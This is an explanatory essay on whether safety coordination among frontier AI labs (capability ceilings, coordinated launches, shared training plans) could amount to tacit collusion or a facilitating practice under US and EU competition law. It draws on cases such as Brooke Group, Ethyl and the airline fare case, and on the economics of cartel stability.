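# Capability limits, release coordination and tacit collusion among frontier AI labs

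## What tacit collusion is and why frontier AI labs raise the question

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms, without any agreement, keep prices high, or quality or output low, because each expects the others to respond to any move. Economists and competition lawyers have studied it mostly in markets with few sellers, such as cigarettes, cement and petrol. The question now also arises for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many people in and around these companies want the labs to slow down together for the sake of safety, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly called for it. Proposals include limits on model capability, coordinated release dates, and the exchange of training plans. Each might reduce a real danger, but each also resembles practices that have helped sellers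 in other industries to stop competing.

### Two petrol stations

Two petrol stations stand on opposite corners of a remote crossroads, and each owner can see the other's price sign. Each station pays $1.50 a litre for petrol. Drivers buy 10,000 litres a day in total from whichever station is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices are equal. Both stations charge $1.60 a litre, so each earns 10 cents a litre on 5,000 litres, or $500 a day.

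One owner considers cutting to $1.59. If the other did nothing, the cut would bring in every driver and earn 9 cents on 10,000 litres, or $900 a day. But the other owner would see the new sign and match it within the hour. The price-cutter would gain about $17, then earn $450 a day instead of $500. The lower earnings would cancel the gain in about eight hours, so neither owner cuts. The same reasoning applies to raising the price. One owner can post $1.65 at breakfast and go back to $1.60 by lunch if the other doesn't follow. If the other does follow, both earn $750 a day without ever having spoken.

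Without the signs, suppose one owner could win every driver with a secret one-cent discount that the rival takes a month to notice. The owner would make an extra $400 a day for 30 days, or $12,000. Once the rival matched the price, the owner would lose $50 a day, and it would take 240 days for those losses to cancel the gain. An owner who is impatient, or who doubts that the crossroads will still have traffic next year, will cheat. Economists call the cheating a deviation and the time until rivals discover it the detection lag. Collusion is easier to sustain when that lag is short.

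### Why it is lawful

The standard American definition of tacit collusion comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). The Court used the term for when the few sellers in a market share monopoly power without conspiring. They set prices above the competitive level "by recognizing their shared economic interests and their interdependence", which the Court described as "not in itself unlawful".

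The facts of that case illustrate the idea. Six firms dominated American cigarette-making, and for years their list prices rose together twice a year, regardless of inflation, costs or demand. Then in 1980 Liggett, whose market share had fallen from above 20% to little more than 2%, introduced generic cigarettes at a list price roughly 30% below that of branded ones. By early 1984 generics had over 4% of the market. Brown & Williamson, which was losing customers fastest, responded with its own generics and larger rebates to wholesalers. Liggett sued, alleging that Brown & Williamson was selling below cost to force generic prices back up.

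Liggett lost because the U.S. Supreme Court found no adequate evidence that Brown & Williamson could have recovered its losses through high prices later. The Court also thought that firms in general would find such coordination very hard to manage without talking. It reasoned that they have only ambiguous signals, which are harder to read when market conditions are changing or unprecedented, and that an attempt to discipline one rival is likely to set off open competition. The market for AI models is changing unusually fast, so the same doubt applies there.

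Buyers may pay as much under tacit collusion as under a cartel, but only the cartel is illegal. One reason is that the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, covers agreements and monopoly, and two petrol station owners who read each other's signs have neither made an agreement nor formed a monopoly. The other is that a judge can forbid a meeting but can hardly order an owner to set prices as if the station opposite did not exist. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, a violation under current US law requires additional conduct that is evidence of an agreement.

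### The minimum of law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The most important element here is agreement, meaning a shared commitment between firms. A plaintiff may prove an agreement from the firms' conduct, but parallel behaviour alone is not enough.

Once an agreement exists, a US court applies one of two tests. Under the rule of reason, it weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Under the per se rule, it condemns certain agreements between rivals regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. This rule ordinarily covers agreements to limit output as well as the more familiar case of price-fixing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these tests to a joint halt in AI development. A lab that decides on its own to pause, even under public pressure,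 runs little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact to pause looks like a naked limit on output and could be illegal per se. Felstead argues that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties for defection needed to make a pause hold would also prove that an agreement exists.

European Union law covers more conduct than US law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements between firms and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Since its Dyestuffs judgment of 1972, the EU's Court of Justice has understood concerted practices as coordination that stops short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation. A firm may still watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, but contact that removes uncertainty about their future conduct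 can count as a concerted practice. If a firm takes part in such contact and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it used what it learned unless it shows otherwise. Two labs that exchanged confidential plans without promising each other anything could therefore breach EU law even where they might not breach US law. Article 101 also exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains.

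### The market in late 2026

Three companies receive nearly all the money that businesses spend on calling AI models from their own software. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, puts Anthropic's share of this spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. The sum of the squares of these shares, the usual measure of market concentration, is about 4,070. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

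Other measures rank the companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that among 162 firms that named a main platform for building AI agents, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of business customers of the spending platform Ramp paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, had 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. All three measures show few sellers, but not stable positions. By Menlo Ventures' figures, for example, Google's share was 21% a year earlier.

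The labs compete first on capability, and then on price, usage limits, speed and launch date. They charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate rates for text going in, text coming out, and earlier text that the model re-reads from a cache. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the moves of one summer and reads them as tit-for-tat. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. On August 10 Anthropic made the launch discount on Claude Sonnet 5 permanent, and on August 21 OpenAI took about 20% off GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same headline prices as its predecessor but a cache rate 75% lower. For agents that write code, this lowers the total bill by nearly as much. On September 22 both companies launched cheaper models. A week later OpenAI halved a cache rate, making it the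 same fraction of the input price as Anthropic's.

Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that the same-day launches were the labs' first since their chiefs had called for a slowdown. Anthropic raised its usage limits at the same time. Google cut the price of its entry subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), while Meta launched its first paid tiers. In November, Kharazian reported that the average price per million tokens had fallen 21% in a month.

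This is poor evidence for collusion on price in 2026 and rather good evidence against it. It does show that the two largest sellers watch each other closely and respond within days or weeks, as the petrol station owners needed to do. But each sees only part of what the other charges. Large customers commit to spending millions of dollars a year in return for negotiated discounts, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report from The Information that Anthropic ends the discount once a customer reaches the usage limit in its contract. These terms don't appear on public price lists. In *Brooke Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that oligopolists are most likely to compete on price through means less visible than list prices. By Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI earn from Ramp's customers, so both sellers have a strong incentive to offer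 large customers discounts that the other can't see.

Any coalition of frontier labs would also leave some rivals outside. The most important are the Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026 the best of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only publicly released models, so the labs' lead may be longer if unreleased models are included. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

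These outsiders seem to do a good deal to hold down prices at the cheap end of the market, although Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at only 4% of spending and 19% of usage. Woolf notes that without the 80% price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have lost to a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. A shortage of computing power would normally limit such a rival, and Moonshot did stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July. But Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let other companies host the model on their own machines. A coalition that held back for two months might keep its customers, but if it held back for a year, it would probably be selling models no better than free ones.

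US antitrust enforcers are already watching the AI industry. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that his staff talk about information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reported that month to be working together against Chinese copying of their models, but Assefi declined to discuss that case.

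### Four labs and three promises

The safety case for acting together starts from a dilemma much like the one at the crossroads. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework able to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains their reasoning that everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows alone falls behind the rest. Each lab needs to see that the others are slowing down too, and to know that any lab that stops cooperating will gain little by it. A cartel needs the same two things, but different people benefit. Drivers pay for the lack of competition at the crossroads, whereas a slowdown might spare the public a catastrophe.

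An invented example makes the comparison easier to test. Four labs with equal sales, equal costs and equally good models form a safety coalition, a group that accepts common limits in order to reduce risks from AI. They make three promises:

1. No lab will train or release a model that scores above an agreed level on a test of automated AI research, that is, of how well the model can do an AI researcher's job. This is a capability ceiling.
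2. Each lab will give the others 30 days' notice of any launch, and none will launch before a common earliest date. This is release coordination.
3. Every quarter the labs will tell one another what they are going to train, when, and with how much computing power. This is training-plan disclosure.

None of the promises mentions price. Open-weight developers are outside the coalition and three to six months behind. Treating the four labs as equals is a simplification that makes collusion seem more likely, because firms as unequal as the real ones usually find it harder to settle on terms that suit them all.

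The worry itself is an argument with four premises:

1. The labs are few, and they watch each other.
2. The three measures make rivals' conduct easier to see, or make cheating less profitable.
3. With the measures in place, the conditions for stable collusion are met.
4. Price, quality or output suffers as a result.

The first premise is largely true of the real market, with the reservation about private contracts. The second needs care, because list prices are already public and 30 days' notice of a launch adds information about the product rather than its price. With that notice, a lab that might otherwise learn of a rival's new model on the morning it goes on sale has a month to prepare a price cut for that morning, so the rival can expect to win fewer customers. Whether that is enough for the third premise depends on how much the labs value future profit, how long a secret discount stays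 secret, and how likely it is that some new model eliminates the profits at stake. The fourth does not follow automatically from the third, because firms that could sustain high prices sometimes compete on price anyway.

That last premise can conceal two kinds of harm. The direct harm is that customers get less capable products. In the example, the ceiling alone causes this harm, even if the four labs compete for every contract. The harm is deliberate, since the missing capability is the one the coalition considers dangerous. The facilitating harm is that collusion on price becomes easier. Suppose the cost of running a model halves. Ordinarily, at least one lab would cut its price to win customers. In the coalition, each lab has seen the others' plans for the quarter, knows that no launch is about to draw its customers away, and may leave its price unchanged. Customers then pay more than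 they otherwise would for the same model, with no gain in safety.

Lawyers call conduct with this second effect a facilitating practice, and US courts have struggled with it, notably in the 1984 Ethyl case about petrol additives. The two harms also call for different remedies. If the labs sent their training plans to an outside auditor instead of to each other, much of the facilitating harm might disappear while most of the safety benefit remained. No redesign of this kind would remove the direct harm, because a capability ceiling has an effect only if customers get less capable models than they otherwise would.

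## Facilitating practices in competition law

A facilitating practice is conduct that makes collusion easier to reach or maintain, usually because rivals can see one another's moves sooner or gain less by cheating. It leaves each firm free to choose its own price. Two petrol station owners would form a cartel if they met and agreed to charge $1.60. If both charged $1.60 only because each could read the other's sign, that would be parallel conduct. If each owner started posting tomorrow's price at noon today, that would be a facilitating practice. Neither would have promised anything, but an owner who wanted to charge $1.65 could post that price, see how the other responded, and withdraw it before losing any sales.

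If the two owners bought a delivery tanker together, they would have an ordinary joint venture, in which rivals pool resources to do something more cheaply than either could alone. A joint venture can also contain a facilitating practice, such as the tanker driver telling each owner how much fuel the other had ordered. A court would then have to separate the useful part of the arrangement from the harmful part, and it would have to do the same with a safety coalition.

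### How the practices work

The economist Steven Salop worked on the Ethyl case with colleagues at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. His *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982), an FTC working paper that became a book chapter in 1986, uses the names of two firms from the case in an example with invented numbers. Each firm charges a high or a low price. The table shows their profits per period, with Ethyl's first.

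| | DuPont high | DuPont low |
|---|---|---|
| Ethyl high | 100, 100 | −10, 140 |
| Ethyl low | 140, −10 | 70, 70 |

Both firms would like to be in the top left cell, but it is hard to reach and hard to stay in. If prices start low and Ethyl raises its price first, its profit drops from 70 to −10 until DuPont follows. DuPont earns 140 in the meantime, so it has an incentive to delay. If prices start high, either firm can cut its price and earn 140 until the other notices, after which both earn 70. In each case, the outcome depends on how long the firms' prices differ and how much each firm gains or loses during that time.

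Salop's two mechanisms follow from this. Information exchange shortens the time a rival takes to respond. With advance notice of price changes, for example, DuPont can follow Ethyl's rise on the same day, or match its cut before Ethyl wins any customers. Incentive management changes the profits. In Salop's purest example, each firm contracts with an outsider to pay 50 whenever it charges anyone less than the high price and its rival has not matched the cut. Undercutting then earns 140 − 50 = 90, which is less than the 100 from keeping the high price. High prices are now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. The penalty also gives the firms a way to reach high prices. If Ethyl raises its price first, DuPont earns 90 by keeping its price low and 100 by matching the rise, so Ethyl can expect it to follow.

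A seller can penalise its own discounting through contracts with customers, which look less odd than a contract with an outsider would. Under a most-favoured-customer clause, a seller who gives one buyer a lower price must give it to the others too, so a one-cent discount meant for a single customer costs the seller a cent on every sale. Under a "meet or release" clause, the seller promises either to match a rival's lower offer or to let the buyer go. To use the clause, the buyer has to show the seller the rival's offer, and so reveals secret discounts to the firm the rival was trying to undercut.

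A seller can gain by promising refunds to earlier customers if it later cuts its price, even if its rival makes no such promise. In an example that Salop built on work by the economist Thomas Cooper, only Ethyl makes the promise. DuPont knows that Ethyl is now reluctant to cut its price, and settles at a price slightly below Ethyl's. Ethyl's profit rises from 70 to 80 and DuPont's from 70 to 130. This is awkward for competition law because prices have risen without any agreement between the two sellers.

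Buyers sign these clauses because each buyer values the protection and bears only a small part of the harm, most of which falls on other buyers. Salop pointed out that the clauses insure buyers against overpaying and let them order before they have finished shopping around, and concluded that antitrust analysis has to proceed case by case. The experimental evidence at the time was thin. Salop cited laboratory markets in which the economists David Grether and Charles Plott combined most-favoured-customer clauses, public prices and advance notice of price rises. Prices were significantly higher with all three than with none, but there were too few runs to tell which of the three mattered.

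### Two routes under US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to a facilitating practice only if firms agreed to adopt it, though they need not have agreed on a price. Firms that agree to give one another 30 days' notice of price changes meet this requirement, and a court would normally weigh the agreement's effects under the rule of reason. Anyone harmed by the practice can sue for three times their loss.

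If each firm adopted the practice on its own, section 1 does not apply, even if prices rise. The FTC may still be able to use section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and it can obtain orders about future conduct but not criminal penalties or triple damages. Congress deliberately left "unfair" vague, and the Ethyl case was about whether section 5 covers a practice that firms adopt independently and for ordinary business reasons.

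### The Ethyl case

Oil refiners used to add lead compounds to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Ethyl was the only American producer until DuPont entered in 1948, followed by PPG in 1961 and Nalco in 1964. In 1974 the two largest producers were DuPont, with a market share of 38.4%, and Ethyl, with 33.5%. PPG's share was 16.2% and Nalco's was 11.8%. The squares of these shares add up to about 3,000, compared with about 4,070 for spending on AI models in 2026. The companies' compounds were very similar, and refiners bought about the same amount whether the price rose or fell. New cars needed unleaded petrol, so sales fell from over a billion pounds by weight in 1974 to about 400 million in 1980, which made new competitors unlikely.

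In 1979 the FTC challenged four practices. The producers' contracts promised customers at least 30 days' notice of price rises, and Ethyl and DuPont usually gave a few days more. The producers also announced the rises to the press. All four producers quoted a single delivered price that included freight, which left rivals only one figure to compare. Ethyl and DuPont put most-favoured-customer clauses in their standard contracts, and Nalco put them in some of its contracts.

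The FTC did not allege any agreement. *Opinion of the Commission* (Pertschuk, 1983) contrasted the theory with a section 1 case, since the four companies had followed the practices independently and in parallel but had still significantly reduced competition. As evidence, the FTC pointed to list prices that moved together, stable market shares, and prices that rose despite idle factories. In every year from 1974 to 1979, Ethyl and DuPont earned more than one and a half times the chemical industry's average return. The FTC voted three to one to condemn the combination of most-favoured-customer clauses, delivered pricing and the extra days of notice. It allowed the 30-day notice and the press announcements.

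In *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C.* (1984), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the FTC's order. The majority's legal objection was that companies could not have known which practices were lawful. The FTC had allowed 30 days' notice but condemned notice that was a few days longer, without proof that the extra days made any difference. Under the FTC's test, a company would have to study the practices of all its rivals to find out whether its own were lawful. The court held that, without even a tacit agreement, the FTC must show that the company had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent legitimate reason for its conduct.

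All the producers had such reasons. Ethyl began quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers asked for them. It introduced the most-favoured-customer clause to assure small refiners that large ones such as Texaco would not get a better deal. Ethyl had no competitors to collude with at that time.

The evidence of harm was also weak. Nalco gave discounts on more than 80% of its sales, and PPG on more than a third, reaching 58% in 1979. Ethyl and DuPont mostly refused to discount, but they competed with free equipment, late billing and technical help, which rivals found much harder to detect than a price cut. Competitors learned little from advance notice that they wouldn't have known within hours, because refiners who heard of a price rise rang the other producers to look for a better offer. The practices also began well before the years in dispute. From 1960 to 1974, the price of one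 lead compound rose 17% and that of the other fell 10%, while prices in general rose 57%. Federal controls froze the producers' prices for the last two and a half of those years, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

The argument from innocent origins seems the weakest part of the decision. In Salop's model, a most-favoured-customer clause penalises discounts regardless of the seller's intent, and a clause that was harmless under a monopoly could become harmful when a second seller arrived. The evidence of discounting is harder to answer, although most of it concerns the two small producers. Frontier labs could similarly point to their own private discounts and usage limits. Lumbard, one of the three judges, agreed that the FTC had failed to prove a substantial effect and would have decided the case on that ground alone, leaving open whether section 5 can reach practices that are acceptable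 in some markets and harmful in others.

The decision binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. But that circuit's court of appeals had already set aside a similar order against plywood manufacturers in 1980, because the FTC had not shown that their pricing system affected prices.

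### Airline fares and shipping rates

Advance notice of prices was at issue again in 1992, when the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. The airlines jointly owned the company and used it to send their fares to one another and to travel agents' reservation systems. An airline could give a fare a "first ticket date", when it would go on sale, and a "last ticket date", when it would end, but did not have to keep to either. It could also attach a footnote code that linked the fare to others.

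The Department of Justice, in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al.* (1994), described how this became a negotiation. One airline would file a higher fare with a first ticket date in the future. The others could file the same fare and date, or respond with a different fare. They postponed the dates repeatedly, sometimes for weeks, until every significant airline had filed the same increase for the same day. No airline lost passengers in the meantime, because the proposed fares were not yet on sale.

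An exchange between American and Delta in April 1989 shows how much the airlines could convey in this way. American offered discounts on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended the discounts to all of its own flights on the route. American matched this, but with a last ticket date only a few days away, and also filed a version of the discount that covered just two flights. It then filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, which were both Delta hubs. A Delta employee called this an "obvious retaliation". Delta cut its discounts back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago.

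The department said it had found more than fifty such agreements. An economist working for it estimated that just one of them had cost travellers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The department treated the negotiated fare rises as price-fixing, which is illegal per se. Separately, it argued under the rule of reason that the airlines had agreed to run a system that made coordination unnecessarily easy. This second claim is more relevant to a safety coalition because it did not depend on proof that anyone had settled a particular fare. The department also argued that the dates were of little use to travellers because they were wrong 54% of the time.

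United and USAir settled on the day of the complaint, and the remaining defendants settled in March 1994. The 1994 decree, which was to last ten years, prohibited the airlines from publishing fares before they went on sale and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales that an airline advertised to the public. The case never went to trial, so no court tested the department's account.

European law can apply to announcements that firms make separately and in public. In *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016), the European Commission examined how 14 shipping lines published their planned price increases. On September 26, 2012, two lines announced increases of $525 and $505 per twenty-foot container, starting on November 1. By October 25, twelve more had announced increases of $500 to $550 for the same date. Such rounds of announcements happened 7 to 12 times a year on the routes from East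 Asia to Europe. Over six years the lines never announced a cut, although prices were often falling.

The Commission was concerned that the lines were testing whether they could raise prices without losing customers, and that this might be a concerted practice. The announcements gave only the increase, so customers could not compare total prices. The lines could also postpone or withdraw an increase if too few rivals joined in. They denied any wrongdoing, and the Commission found no evidence of an agreement on price changes. It closed the case without deciding whether they had broken the law, in return for commitments that bound them for three years from December 2016. If the lines announced prices, they had to give the main parts of the full price, announce them no more than 31 days before they took effect, and charge no more than the announced price while it was valid.

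*Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (Monckton Chambers, 2016) describes the container shipping case as a significant departure from *Woodpulp*, a 1993 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that announcing prices to customers was not in itself an infringement. Because the shipping lines settled, no court has decided whether the Commission was entitled to go further.

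These cases depend heavily on whether customers can use the information and whether the seller can easily withdraw it. Refiners planned their purchases around Ethyl's notices, but a traveller who relied on a last ticket date would often have been misled. After 2016, the shipping lines could still announce prices in advance, but they had to honour them. AI labs usually don't commit to meeting the launch dates they announce.

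### Proving an agreement

Rivals who collude seldom put it in writing, so a plaintiff under section 1 of the Sherman Act usually has to ask the court to infer an agreement from their conduct. Courts look for "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond parallel conduct that points to an agreement. A common one is an action that would make sense for a firm only if it expected its rivals to cooperate. For example, American Airlines had little reason to sell cheap tickets between Delta's hubs except to influence Delta. Internal documents can also be evidence, as when a Continental employee wrote that airlines could delay an increase "until we have the full cooperation of all participating" carriers. Matching a rival's price is much weaker evidence, because a firm in a concentrated market often has good reason to do that on its own.

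A plaintiff needs some of this evidence at the outset of a case. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court of the United States considered a complaint against the regional telephone companies created by the break-up of AT&T. Subscribers alleged that the companies had all obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying that moving into a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. A lower court had noted that each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers.

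The Supreme Court ordered the complaint dismissed. A plaintiff must allege facts that, if true, plausibly suggest an agreement, and parallel conduct is not enough if independent firms might equally well have chosen it. The plaintiff need not show that an agreement is probable, and a judge must let a plausible complaint proceed even if the judge doubts that the facts can be proved. The Court was worried about the cost of discovery, when each side searches the other's records, because defendants may settle even a weak case to avoid it.

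Plaintiffs can meet this standard. In *Starr v. Sony BMG* (2010), the Second Circuit revived a complaint against the major record companies because it contained enough facts to suggest an agreement. To reach trial, however, plaintiffs must also produce evidence that tends to rule out independent action. Customers who accused mobile phone companies of fixing the price of text messages met the *Twombly* standard in 2010 but lost at this later stage in 2015.

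### A checklist for the four labs

A plaintiff or the FTC would have to show the following:

1. **The practice.** The firms do something specific that reveals their moves to one another sooner or reduces the profit from cheating.
2. **The market.** There are few enough sellers, and entry is difficult enough, for coordination to last.
3. **Agreement, purpose or lack of a reason.** Under section 1, the firms agreed to adopt the practice. Under section 5, as the Second Circuit interprets it, a firm that acted alone had an anticompetitive purpose or no independent legitimate reason.
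4. **The effect.** Prices are higher, or quality or output lower, than they would be without the practice.
5. **The balance.** Under the rule of reason, the harm to competition outweighs the benefits to competition.

If the per se rule applies, the plaintiff need only prove the agreement and that it is of a prohibited kind.

Suppose first that the four labs in the invented example sign their three promises as a contract, which would prove the agreement. A plaintiff would probably attack the capability ceiling first, as a limit on output that might be illegal per se. The 30-day launch notices and the exchange of training plans would more likely come under the rule of reason, so the plaintiff would need evidence of their effect, most obviously a comparison of prices before and after the contract. The claim would be weak if the labs kept cutting prices as they did in the summer of 2026, but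 much stronger if computing costs fell and prices stopped falling with them. The labs would want to argue that the contract prevents a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision makes it hard to defend a restraint on grounds other than competition.

Now suppose the labs have no contract, but over a few weeks each posts the same ceiling, the same notice period and its own quarterly training plan on its website. A plaintiff under section 1 would need plus factors, and the training plans look like the strongest one. If only one lab published its plans, it would help its rivals and learn nothing in return, so a lab that publishes may be counting on the others to reciprocate. The labs could answer that they all face the same danger and the same pressure from staff and governments, and a court might well accept that as an explanation for parallel conduct. That explanation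 would be less persuasive if a lab had written that it would keep to the ceiling only as long as the others did, and such a statement might itself be an unlawful invitation to collude.

Under section 5, the FTC would have to overcome the labs' safety justifications. A sincere safety policy would probably defeat a case against the ceiling or the launch notice under the Ethyl decision. Sharing training plans privately among the labs would be harder to defend, because a lab that wanted outside scrutiny could send its plans to a regulator or an auditor instead. In the EU, not having a contract would protect the labs much less, because a private exchange of plans could still count as a concerted practice.

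## The conditions under which collusion holds

To win in most of these cases, a plaintiff would have to show that prices rose or quality fell, which could happen only if the four labs had reason not to undercut one another. As in the crossroads example, collusion lasts only if each firm expects cheating to lose it more later than it gains now. Economists express this as an inequality with four quantities.

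### The stability condition

Suppose customers see the four labs' models as identical, and each lab could serve the whole market. At the collusive price, the labs together make a profit of $100 million a month, or $25 million each. A lab that charges slightly less attracts every customer and makes almost $100 million for one month. The others then cut their prices to cost, and from the second month on no lab makes a profit.

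Call the monthly profit from colluding C, the profit in the month of the deviation D, and the monthly profit during the punishment P. The fourth quantity is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values profit one period later relative to profit now. If δ is 0.9, a lab values $1 million next month at $900,000 today, and $1 million the month after at $810,000. A steady profit of C is then worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). The lab will keep colluding if this is at least as much as one month of D followed by P for ever:

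C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP. Collecting the terms with δ gives δ(D − P) ≥ D − C, and therefore:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

The numerator is the lab's gain in the month it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus its monthly loss afterward. For the four labs, the threshold is (100 − 25)/(100 − 0), or 0.75.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, derives a minimum discount factor of 1 − 1/n for collusion to hold among n identical firms. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. It rises because, with more firms, each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose by undercutting the others and more of their customers to win.

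The same inequality applies to the earlier examples. For the petrol station owner whose secret discount goes unnoticed for a month, the threshold is (900 − 500)/(900 − 450), or 0.89 per month. In Salop's table for Ethyl and DuPont, it is (140 − 100)/(140 − 70), or 0.57. Under Salop's penalty contract, even a firm that gives no weight to future profits has no reason to cheat.

If the discount factor reflects only the interest rate, a threshold of 0.75 is easy to reach, because it corresponds to a rate of 33% per period. Even if the four labs could change their prices only once a year, a lab that borrowed at 10% would have a discount factor of 0.91. On this reasoning tacit collusion should be common. But Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, studied the European Commission's merger decisions and found that it saw a risk of tacit collusion rarely,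 and mostly in markets with two firms of similar size. This is evidence of the Commission's beliefs, not firms' behaviour, but it suggests that the simple model leaves out some large obstacles to collusion.

### Secret discounts and false alarms

One obstacle to collusion is that firms may be unable to tell whether a rival has cheated. Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers in a concentrated market want to collude, and argued that they often fail because the agreement is hard to police. A seller who loses customers may not know whether a rival is giving secret discounts or whether it was just a bad month.

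*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 could just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 should probably leave the game. Sellers likewise learn more from many small sales than from a few large ones, and a large customer gives them more reason to cheat. In the market for AI models, where a few customers supply most of the revenue, a lab that lost one of them would notice at once but might not know whether a rival had offered a better model or a lower price. Stigler thought that fixing market shares was probably the best defence against secret price cuts, because a firm whose share grows has visibly broken the agreement.

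Stigler expected secret cheating to keep breaking cartels apart. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars might instead hold a cartel together. In their model, firms can see the market price but not how much each rival produces, so they cannot tell whether a low price comes from a rival secretly increasing output or from weak demand. Whenever the price falls below a certain level, the firms compete hard for a fixed time and then go back to colluding. The threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable, so no firm cheats. Weak demand still sets off price wars, and the firms have to fight them because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame the low price on weak demand.

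Ivaldi and colleagues present a simplified version that shows how long these wars need to be. Each of two firms sees only its own sales, and in any period demand may disappear. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has disappeared or its rival has undercut it, so it starts a price war. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. If demand disappears in one period out of ten, each war must last at least two periods, and the firms spend about a sixth of the time fighting. If it disappears in three periods out of ten, each war must last at least four periods, and the firms fight more than half the time. If the chance of demand disappearing is above about 44%, no war is long enough to deter cheating.

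Price cuts alone therefore don't prove that firms are competing normally. The AI price cuts of summer 2026 could in principle have been a punishment within a collusive arrangement, but such a punishment follows a period of high prices and ends with a return to them. AI prices were still falling in November, which ordinary competition, helped by lower computing costs, explains better.

### Features of the market

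Ivaldi and colleagues discuss the market features that raise or lower the threshold. The table gives their reasons, with a rating of each feature for frontier labs.

| Feature | Why it matters | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Each has more to lose and less to gain by cheating | Helps collusion |
| Easy entry | If newcomers will take the profits anyway, a price war costs a cheater little | Hinders it, mainly at the cheap end |
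| Frequent price changes | Rivals can respond to a cut sooner | Helps for list prices, less for negotiated contracts |
| Transparency | Rivals notice cheating and start fewer price wars by mistake | Mixed |
| Similar costs and quality | A firm with an advantage has less to fear from a price war | Labs' differences hinder it |
| Similar capacity | A large firm gains more by cheating, and small rivals can do little to punish it | Labs' differences probably hinder it |
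| Innovation | Firms that may soon lose or conquer the market care less about future price wars | Strongly hinders it |

The first row needs qualification because the labs' market shares are so unequal. Google has a 9% share on Menlo Ventures' measure. If customers regarded all models as identical and Google could serve everyone, it would give up the other 91% of the market by colluding, so its threshold would be 0.91. Anthropic, with a 55% share, would have a threshold of 0.45. This calculation exaggerates the gap between the thresholds, since Google could not win every customer with a small price cut. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that unequal shares usually reflect some other difference between firms, such as cost or quality.

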